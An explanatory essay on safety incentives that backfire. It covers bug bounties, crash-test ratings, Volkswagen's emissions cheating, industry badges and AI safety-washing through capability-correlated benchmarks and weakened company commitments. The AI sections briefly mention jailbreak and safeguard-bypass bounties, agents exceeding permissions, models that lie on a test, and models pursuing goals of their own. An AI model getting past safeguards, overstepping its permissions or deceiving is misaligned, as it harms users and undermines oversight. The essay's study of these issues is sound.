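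The bounty itself probably didn't backfire. It helped curl's users for years, and though it wasted a lot of the developers' time in 2025, there is no sign that it made curl less safe. The volume of reports has since slightly reduced safety, though no bounty was involved. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that more people can help with them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit each flaw before users get the fix.

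### What larger rewards bought at Google

The best evidence that bounties work comes from Google's main program, before AI reports became a problem. In July 2024 Google raised its highest reward from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the rewards for its least important products almost unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, and counts 957 distinct security flaws reported by 487 researchers.

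| Kind of flaw | Found per month before | Found per month after | Change in number | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% | +177% |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | +230% |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | +157% |

The number of flaws found each month in the most sensitive group of products, where a single fault could affect users worldwide, rose by three. Their share of all flaws found rose from about 1% to almost 7%. That works out at roughly one every three months before the change and ten every three months after it. Two Google programs that kept their rewards the same had no significant change in any kind of flaw.

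The evidence that the total rose is weaker. A rising trend could produce a higher average after July even if the rewards had no effect, so Wang and colleagues also tested for a sudden jump in that month. They estimated that the total jumped by 10 flaws a month, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. When they left out flaws in Google's cloud products, which got a separately advertised bounty that October, the total no longer rose at all. The rise in flaws in the most sensitive products held up in both tests.

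Most people who report flaws seem to care little about the exact size of the reward. The number of newcomers stayed about the same after the increase, but a few of them were unusually productive. Researchers who already took part found more of the valuable flaws than before. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers are either professionals, who go where the pay is best, or people who come across a flaw while using a product. If so, a company can attract skilled work by raising only its top rewards, without attracting many more beginners.

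Google paid an average of $1,507 per flaw before the change and $4,175 after it, and its monthly spending rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. The increase is small for a company of Google's size, and would be worthwhile if even one of the extra finds prevented a serious break-in. But most of the study's researchers work at Google, which also decided how severe each flaw was. They could not tell how many of the flaws Google's own engineers would have found anyway. They also ended the main analysis at the end of 2024 because AI tools and rival bounties changed the market soon afterward. Large rewards give people more reason to submit speculative reports written with chatbots, so the same increase might attract far more worthless reports today.

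### Deposits, caps and track records

Programs that want to keep paying bounties have tried to discourage bad reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists the rules these programs have introduced. Cantina, a bounty platform, asks researchers for a deposit on each report and keeps it if the report is spam. Immunefi, another platform, limits newcomers to one report a day until they have earned a reward. GitHub requires a working demonstration of each flaw. Code4rena sets a limit for each researcher based on how many of their past reports were valid, and the Node.js project stopped accepting reports from researchers with no track record. Bugcrowd, whose queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, began permanently banning people who send masses of poor reports.

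Each of these rules also puts off some honest people. A deposit is harder for a student to afford than for a security firm, and disputes over it take time. Stenberg rejected a fee for similar reasons. A demand for proof can be impossible to meet without carrying out an attack. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, reported private keys it had found exposed. Reviewers closed the reports without payment because GitGuardian hadn't shown that the keys worked, which would have meant using them to break in.

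When reviewers rely on track records, a good newcomer may struggle to build the record needed to get a fair reading. Zheng and colleagues studied 9,942 published reports on HackerOne and picked out pairs that were nearly identical but had different outcomes. Reviewers tended to favor the sender with the better reputation.

Software that removed only the invalid reports would avoid these problems. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, as a reviewer, and it accepted about 72% of the invalid reports and rejected 9% of the valid ones. Newer models may well do better, but a filter has to be very accurate to be safe, because rejecting a valid report may leave a flaw unfixed.

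### Rules that keep out researchers but not attackers

Oyama and colleagues modeled what happens when such rules discourage skilled researchers. In the model, researchers and criminals race to find the same severe flaws in a company's software. The company pays a bounty and fixes the flaw if a researcher finds it first, but suffers a break-in if a criminal does. Researchers join the race until the expected gain only just covers the effort of complying with the platform's rules, so stricter rules mean fewer researchers. Criminals don't file reports, so the rules don't apply to them, and they find flaws first more often when fewer researchers are competing.

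The company's expected cost has three parts:

cost = damage from break-ins + bounties paid + β × E

E is the total effort researchers put into searching. β (beta) is the triage work each unit of effort creates for the company, which depends on how many reports arrive and how long each one takes. Strict rules raise the first part of the cost and lower the other two. In the main example, where the units are arbitrary, stricter rules cut the number of researchers from 25.8 to 8.8 while the company leaves its bounty unchanged.

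| Triage burden (β) | Cost with loose rules | Cost with strict rules | Effect of strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.6 | 18.65 | 16.48 | −2.17 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

When triage costs nothing, the strict rules leave the company 1.18 worse off, because the extra break-ins cost more than it saves on bounties. The rules also reduce researchers' total effort by about 5.6 units, which saves 5.6 × β in triage, where β is the triage cost per unit of effort. The rules therefore help the company only if β is above about 0.211.

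Even above the threshold, break-ins are more common than they would be with loose rules, so the stricter rules in this model reduce safety at every value of β. The company is better off only because it saves more on triage than it loses to criminals. Its customers, whose data the criminals steal, don't share in that saving.

Companies that would lose more from a break-in should be warier of strict rules. The threshold falls to 0.118 if a break-in costs a third as much as in the main example, and rises to 0.849 if it costs more than three times as much. A platform may not notice the harm, because each remaining researcher has fewer rivals, so average earnings and success rates rise even as the software gets less protection.

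In this model, a company that can adjust its bounty has little use for strict rules. If it gets too many reports, it can offer less money, which reduces the number of researchers without making it harder for the rest to take part. In the main example, such a company never gains from strict rules, however heavy its triage burden. The curl project similarly cut its bounty to zero, but that didn't keep the number of reports down for long.

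The model's biggest weakness is that it contains no false reports. Everyone in it searches for real flaws, so the results include the harm from strict rules but omit much of the benefit, since platforms mainly want such rules to remove junk reports. The numbers are also illustrative, and the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20 under more realistic assumptions about how often criminals win. Criminals and researchers may also look for different flaws, in which case losing researchers would help criminals less.

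Oyama and colleagues offer a test that a company can apply to its own records. A rule has certainly saved the company money if the savings on triage and bounties exceed the cost of a break-in multiplied by the drop in valid reports of severe flaws. Suppose a new rule saves $300,000 a year, valid severe reports fall from 12 to 10, and a break-in would cost $2 million. The savings are far below the $4 million that two break-ins would cost, so the rule fails the test. It may still have saved money, since criminals may never find those two flaws, but the company shouldn't assume so.

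### Uber's payment to data thieves

In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had copied its data and wanted money. They had taken records on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's license numbers. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty program, which normally paid no more than $10,000. In return, the hackers signed agreements to keep quiet, which also falsely stated that they had not taken any data.

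The US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier data breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, learned of the new theft ten days after testifying to the commission and did not tell the commission about it. Uber admitted the new theft a year later, under a new chief executive. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge later sentenced him to three years of probation.

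An honest bounty hunter stops after showing that a flaw exists and doesn't threaten anyone. These two had stolen data and demanded payment, so the bounty was in effect a ransom. The payment may have done some good, since Uber fixed the weakness and got the hackers to promise to delete the data. But 57 million people had no chance to watch for fraud, and regulators couldn't respond to a breach they didn't know about. Prosecutors noted that the same pair later broke into another company and tried to extort it. An early report to the police might have stopped them, so there is a good argument that the payment lowered safety.

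Most bounty programs ask researchers to keep a flaw secret until the company has fixed it, because announcing it earlier would help attackers. Secrecy becomes a problem when it has no end date or covers harm that has already happened. The curl project used HackerOne to publish every report after dealing with it, including the false ones, so outsiders could see what the project had rejected.

### Bounties for AI safety

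OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer bounties for flaws in their AI systems. An undated essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, compares their terms and criticizes them as too narrow. These were the main offers when it appeared:

| Program | What it pays for | Reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | AI agents that cause material harm, for example by exceeding their permissions | $250 on average over three months | Anyone |
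| OpenAI, biology | A general way past one product's safeguards on biological weapons | $25,000 | Approved applicants who sign a secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic | New general ways past its safeguards on biological weapons | Up to $35,000 | Approved or invited researchers who sign a secrecy agreement |
| Google | AI systems that take harmful actions or leak private data | Up to $20,000 | Anyone |

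The open programs leave out some of the worst harms. OpenAI's and Google's don't pay people for getting a model to produce forbidden content, even if it is dangerous. A member of the public who found that a model would help with a biological weapon could report it, but would have no clear claim to a reward. Google sends reports about content to separate channels. OpenAI's reason for the exclusion is that such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". This has some merit, because an engineer can close a hole in a program and test that it has closed, but a model can produce harmful text in countless ways, and a company that paid for each one might have to keep paying indefinitely.

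The biology programs do cover one of the gravest dangers, but only approved people can take part, and they can't discuss what they find. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most software bounties, because a published method could help someone make a weapon before the company has a fix. Screening applicants also prevents mass submissions like those that overwhelmed curl. But screening excludes capable people who lack credentials, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking whether the company fixed the problems it paid people to find.

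OpenAI's public program also requires that a flaw work at least half the time. This spares reviewers from chasing flukes, but attackers can try more than once. A method that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. The essay proposes a much lower threshold, or accepting flaws that have worked only once. However, a single success would be hard to tell from an invented one, as curl's reviewers have found. A better compromise might be to accept any success rate that the company can confirm by running the method many times itself, since a computer can do most of that work.

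When the essay was written, OpenAI's safety program had rewarded reports of only six flaws. According to the essay, the most likely explanation is that the systems are already fairly robust, but too few people may know of the program, or OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders can't tell. The essay recommends that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, cover more kinds of harm, pay more for the most serious ones, and make it easier for people without experience to join. It also suggests using AI to grade submissions, which would help a great deal if companies opened their programs and got ten reports a day.

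Higher pay would probably help, if Google's experience with software is a guide. OpenAI's top reward for an ordinary security flaw is several times what it offered for getting past its safeguards on biological weapons. Some professionals can do either kind of work, and many of them will choose the better-paid one. Money may matter less to people who report dangers out of conscience, and a token payment could discourage some of them, so the $250 average is poorly suited to attracting either group.

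Other obstacles to reporting are unrelated to pay. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of all three companies. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or couldn't tell which one to use.

They also found that those who receive a report seldom pass it on, although some flaws affect many companies' models. This makes secrecy agreements riskier for AI than for most software. A researcher who finds such a flaw and signs an agreement with one developer may be unable to warn the others. Without the bounty, the researcher might have warned them all, so a payment that makes one model safer could leave several others less safe. Nobody has documented a case of this, and an agreement could easily allow confidential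 warnings to other developers. Longpre and colleagues have built a free reporting form that can send the same report to several developers at once.

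## Safety ratings and labels that firms earn without becoming safer

A safety rating or label covers a whole product or company, unlike a bug bounty, which pays for individual flaws. Some labels bring a tax credit or lighter inspection as well as a better reputation. Buyers rely on ratings because they can't crash-test a car or sample a factory's waste themselves. A firm can therefore profit from a good rating without becoming safer, and people who trust the rating may take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

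### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it added a "small overlap" test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier, as when a front corner strikes a tree. Such a crash bypasses a typical car's main front structure. The institute tested the driver's side because cars always have a driver but not always a passenger.

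IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) repeated the small overlap crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | Did the structure look the same on both sides? |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Yes |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Yes |
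| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | No |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Yes |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | No |

The crash pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door opened. In the Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar holding the door hinges tore off. The Forester and CX-5 also held up much worse on the passenger's side, although they looked symmetrical. IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only. The other three vehicles had similar structural results on both sides.

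An older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, shows how closely the carmakers had followed the ratings. When the engineers ran it on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, both did well. Many models are sold worldwide, and countries where the driver sits on the right run this test on that side, so carmakers have a reason to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and no one had been running it on the passenger's side, where the RAV4 protected its front passenger badly.

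The rating probably didn't backfire. There is no evidence that front passengers were safer before 2012, and the institute had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more cars sooner. Some families may have chosen a RAV4 for its rating over a car that would have protected a passenger better, but nobody knows how many.

The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and 10 midsize cars earned good ratings in the first round, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). Its top award for 2018 required a good or acceptable passenger-side rating. In April 2018, five of seven small SUVs in a new round earned good ratings, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018), compared with one of seven two years earlier. Both samples are small, but the change is what one would expect if carmakers had neglected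 the passenger's side mainly because nobody tested it.

### Diesels that recognized the test

A carmaker that strengthens one side of a car still improves it. Volkswagen, by contrast, sold diesels whose pollution controls fully turned on only during tests.

Software in Volkswagen's cars detected the official US test by checking the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to a violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. During normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen admitted that 11 million cars worldwide had the software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *VW and Audi give back Green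 Car of the Year awards* (2015).

Two of these models, the Volkswagen Jetta TDI and the Audi A3 TDI, had won the Green Car of the Year award from the US magazine Green Car Journal, for 2009 and 2010 respectively. *VW and Audi Returning Green Car Of The Year® Awards* (2015) explains that the magazine had relied on emissions certificates from the EPA and California's air regulator to decide which cars were eligible. The magazine withdrew both awards in September 2015, after the regulators declared the certificates invalid.

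Buyers of the 2009 Jetta TDI could also claim a $1,300 federal tax credit, according to the IRS announcement *Vehicles Certified as Qualified Advanced Lean-Burn Technology Vehicles* (2008). The amount depended on fuel economy. But Volkswagen could not have sold the car in the United States without an EPA certificate, so the credit, like the award, depended on a test that Volkswagen had cheated on. The magazine and the tax agency did not independently check the result, but each gave Volkswagen a further benefit for passing.

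The award and the credit probably didn't cause the cheating, since permission to sell the cars was worth far more to Volkswagen than either. But the credit may still have backfired by persuading people to buy the diesels. Suppose it persuaded 500 people who would otherwise have bought gasoline cars that just met the legal limit for nitrogen oxide. If their diesels emitted 40 times the limit, which was the worst case, they would produce as much nitrogen oxide as 20,000 of the gasoline cars. The diesels did use less fuel, which was the purpose of the credit, but the government would have been paying people to switch to cars that did more harm to local air quality.

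### A badge for the chemical industry

A firm that joins an industry club can sometimes get a badge just by promising to improve, whereas carmakers have to submit a car for testing to get a safety rating.

The US chemical industry's trade association started a program called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. All members had to adopt the program's ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a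 company for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used a federal register of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. The number of firms in the program rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each plant by how much it differed from plants of its size in the same line of business:

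relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

Firms with higher relative emissions were more likely to belong to the program in 1990. King and Lenox had expected this, because a dirty firm gains more from being able to say it follows accepted practice. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that the program slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up. When they adjusted for all fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, although this check relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make members look dirtier.

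Even if the program did not lead its members to pollute less, it may have led other firms to do so. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept improving at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. If so, it could have made the public safer overall while protecting its members from pressure.

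Such a badge can do harm by making firms look alike, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Suppose 20 of 100 plants are heavy polluters, and a regulator can inspect only 20 plants. If the plants respond to criticism in different ways, the regulator may learn enough to catch 15 of the polluters. If all 100 have the same badge and the regulator has to choose at random, it will catch four on average.

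The study appears to have changed the program. By 2002 the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with outside checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". Stricter rules don't guarantee lower emissions, however, because a company can pass an outside audit while its plants pollute as much as before if the auditor only confirms that it follows its own procedures.

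### Whether good deeds excuse bad ones

A badge could also lower safety through moral licensing, if earning it makes people feel freer to cut corners. Engineers whose company has just won a safety award might feel they have done their share and skip a tedious check.

The best-known workplace evidence is a field experiment reported in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 people and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving. This increased the number who shirked their main duties by 24%.

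Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* explains the design, using figures from an earlier version of the study. Online workers were paid partly in advance to transcribe images. They could cheat by taking the money and doing nothing, or by falsely reporting that an image was unreadable. The employer said it would donate to an education charity run by UNICEF. When it said the donation was on the workers' behalf, the number who cheated rose by 30%. Cheating rose by 53% when the researchers cut wages and gave the equivalent of 29% of the wage to charity, but some of those workers may have cheated because they resented the lower pay.

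*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2022) found the opposite in a similar experiment. The economists Vanessa Burbano and Bennett Chiles hired online workers to enter information into websites and make phone calls. They secretly owned the websites and phone numbers, so they could see who had lied about doing the work. Workers who had read about the employer's social and environmental values misbehaved less. In an earlier version of the paper, *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (2018), such a message reduced the number of falsely reported calls by 0.65 out of five, slightly more than signing an honor code did.

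The wording of the donation message may explain the disagreement. Burbano and Chiles point out that in the 2017 version of List and Momeni's study, the effect was statistically significant only when the employer said it donated on the workers' behalf, which companies rarely say. Workers may feel licensed to behave badly by a good deed they can count as their own, but more obliged to behave well toward an employer that does good itself. By that reasoning, a safety award to a named team would be riskier than one to the whole company.

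Pressure to do good may also lead to misconduct. Chicago Booth describes research by Sam Yam and colleagues on employees in China and the United States who went out of their way to help coworkers. Employees who helped because of outside pressure felt more entitled afterward, which led to more misconduct, such as taking office property, while those who helped for their own reasons felt no more entitled than before. Safety rewards may have a similar effect, since they are a kind of outside pressure, but the study relied heavily on self-reports.

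Most of the wider research on moral licensing has replicated poorly. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) repeated randomly chosen published studies online, with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals, and reported results for 25 findings. In the table, "consistency" means that good behavior led to more good behavior.

| Result | Original studies | Repeated studies |
|---|---|---|
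| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |

The original studies were also too small. If the true effects were as weak as the ones Donnelly and colleagues found, the typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting its effect.

Licensing may still occur under narrower conditions. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 217 results from 31,242 people. It found reliable licensing only in experiments that measured bad acts, such as cheating, and not in those that measured whether people did fewer good acts. The effect was small, a quarter of a standard deviation. If this applies to safety work, licensing is more likely to lead people to falsify a test than to stop volunteering for extra tests.

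*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments and found that licensing depended on whether other people were watching. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 standard deviations when people were observed and about zero when they weren't. This would explain why so many online replications failed, since online participants are mostly unobserved. It fits less well with List and Momeni's result, which also came from online workers.

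If Rotella and colleagues are right, public awards carry more risk than private thanks, because winners know others have seen their good deed. But these experiments mostly test brief acts by individuals, such as donating or cheating in a game, and can't show how engineers behave in the months after their company wins an award. Moral licensing is therefore a much weaker reason to distrust safety ratings than the RAV4's door or Volkswagen's software.

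### Ratings that made products safer

The small overlap test worked on the side of the car it measured. By 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response to it, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned good ratings, according to IIHS. The older test had worked even better. Most models had earned good ratings in it for more than a decade, and no vehicle had received anything less in over four years. A carmaker can hardly fake a car's strength in a crash test that someone else runs, though the scores don't measure how many lives the stronger cars saved.

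Once every car earns a good rating, the rating no longer helps buyers choose or gives carmakers a reason to improve. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety responded by adding a harder crash test, and later by testing the other side of the car. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, by contrast let each company set its own targets and report its own progress.

Industry clubs can work too. Joseph Rees studied the US nuclear industry in detail and concluded that its safety club, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox note that this club had fewer members than Responsible Care and that its members competed less with one another. The club could also turn to a government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Writing for the Tuck School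 of Business, King lists outside pressure and impartial checks among the features of effective programs.

The successful raters took measurements themselves or could have someone else take them, and poor performers had something to lose. Checking results also mattered. King and Lenox could look beyond the Responsible Care badge to plants' actual emissions only because the law required chemical plants to report them. Ratings of AI companies mostly lack this kind of public record.

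Raters also have to decide how predictable to make a test. Carmakers could redesign 97 vehicles because they knew exactly what the small overlap test involved, and Volkswagen could cheat because its software could recognize an emissions test. A crash tester could announce the type of crash but choose the side at random, so that a car with one strong side would fail half the time. That would cost no more than testing one side, but two equally lopsided cars could get opposite ratings, which would mislead buyers. Testing both sides avoids this but requires crashing twice as many cars. An emissions tester could measure cars on ordinary roads at unannounced times, which would make the test much harder for software to recognize.

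## Safety-washing: when AI companies gain credit for safety they have not delivered

An AI company is safety-washing when it gains credit for safety it doesn't have. AI companies earn much of their reputation for safety from things they write themselves, such as research papers, test results and promises about what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A good reputation helps a company hire researchers, win customers and stay on good terms with regulators.

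### Safety-washing and honest failure

*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) proposed the term on the online forum LessWrong in July, adapting it from "greenwashing", which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. One example was a startup that planned to train AI models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A reader replied that people working on AI ethics had already used the word in 2018. *Beware safety washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described subtler methods. For instance, a company could set up a safety team and show it off to journalists but give it little power.

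A reader of the post reasonably objected that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to show that a company is doing it wrong. This is a reason to compare a company's conduct with its own claims rather than with an ideal. By that standard, a company is safety-washing when it makes a claim about safety, an audience rewards it for the claim, and its conduct falls short of the claim.

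Safety-washing and honest failure can both start with a promise that a company doesn't keep. Suppose a company wins praise for promising that outsiders will test its next model, but runs out of time. If it announces this before the release, people can withdraw their praise and customers can wait. If it releases the model and says nothing, or quietly rewrites the promise, it keeps credit it hasn't earned. The company's motives matter less than whether it discloses the failure, since employees can sincerely believe in a safety program that does very little.

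Safety-washing backfires when people act on a company's false claims about safety. For example, a careful engineer might join the company because of those claims and help it build dangerous models sooner. Nobody has measured how often companies safety-wash or how often it backfires.

### Benchmarks that mostly measure ability

Companies often support claims about safety with scores on a safety benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether these scores measure anything besides how capable a model is. They worked in four steps:

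1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic.
2. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that no single benchmark would dominate.
3. They combined the 12 scores into one, using principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most.
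4. They ran the same models on safety benchmarks and calculated how closely each one ranked the models in order of their combined score.

If B_ij is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j, and the w's are the weights from step 3, then

capability score of model i = w₁B_i1 + w₂B_i2 + … + w₁₂B_i12

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, because a model good at mathematics was usually good at the other subjects too. The correlation in step 4 is 100% if a safety benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the capability score, and −100% if the order is reversed. The table shows some of the results, with every benchmark arranged so that a higher score means a safer model.

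| Safety benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people of different groups alike | 33.2% |
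| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks for getting past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first four safety benchmarks in the table therefore correlate more strongly with general ability than ability benchmarks usually do with one another. A company can raise its scores on them by training a bigger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem.

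Two measures of calibration, which is how well a model knows when it might be wrong, show how easily it arises. If a model answers a share p of questions correctly and always states the same confidence c, its Brier score, where lower is better, is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part measures calibration. The second shrinks as a good model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, and its score is 0.09. A model that is right 95% of the time but assigns 100% confidence to every answer is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.05. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first part alone.

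A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer in that respect, even if it improved only because it got bigger. But the improvement would have come anyway, so it lacks additionality, like research a firm would have done without a subsidy. The bottom of the table also shows that more capable models knew more about weapons, so scores on the benchmarks at the top can rise while models become more dangerous. A low correlation proves little by itself, since a benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero. The models in the study are now old, and Ren and colleagues noted that some benchmarks seem to have measured something distinct in earlier models before becoming tests of general ability, so developers would need to recalculate the correlations for new models.

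Ren and colleagues blame safety-washing on public relations, researchers who describe ordinary work as safety work to win grants, and a habit of counting whatever a well-known safety team publishes as safety research. Warnings from a benchmark's creators don't seem to help much. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting results on one set of questions from a social bias test as a measure of safety, even though the test's creators included that set only for comparison.

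In a 2022 reply to Scholl, Dan Hendrycks, who later took part in the study, suggested addressing the problem with a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces the risk of catastrophe. Other readers expected people to fill it in as a formality, and worried that it would push researchers with nothing to say about safety to claim a benefit. A benchmark's correlation with capability is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, although researchers can still choose which models to include.

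Companies may also gain credit for safety research that avoids awkward subjects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, misinformation or persuasion. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives steer companies away from findings that could hurt sales. But the share was only 6% for the universities, which have no products to protect, so most of the neglect must have other causes. One is probably that outsiders lack access to data on how people use AI systems.

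### What companies promised the White House

Specific promises are easier to check than research. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence that each company had carried them out by the end of 2024.

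The average company satisfied 53% of the items. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average score for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority, which suggests the 2023 warning about safety teams with little power was reasonable.

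These scores may be too low, because a company got no credit for work it kept private, and secrecy about security can be sensible. Other scores are too high. The best average, 92%, was for labeling AI-generated images and sound, but half the companies made no models that produce either and mostly got full marks for having nothing to label. Every company also got credit for reporting what its models can do, which is a normal part of selling them. Nobody knows how many items companies would have satisfied without making any promise. The study therefore shows that companies received credit for commitments they can't prove they kept, but not that the commitments changed their behavior.

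In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49%. A score just under the limit might be luck, but it is also what one would expect if xAI had worked on the model until it passed.

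Gallagher's article, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking of AI companies' safety policies, includes a less clear case. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy appeared to require safeguards in case such a model pursued goals of its own. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the safeguards that went with the rating, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the policy's standard. It called the policy's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. This is closer to an honest failure than xAI's release because OpenAI disclosed the gap, although many readers would have stopped at the introduction.

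### How the promises got weaker

The policies in both cases are safety frameworks, in which a developer explains how it will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 12 companies had one by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the strongest promise any company had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the gap isn't due to a lack of known methods.

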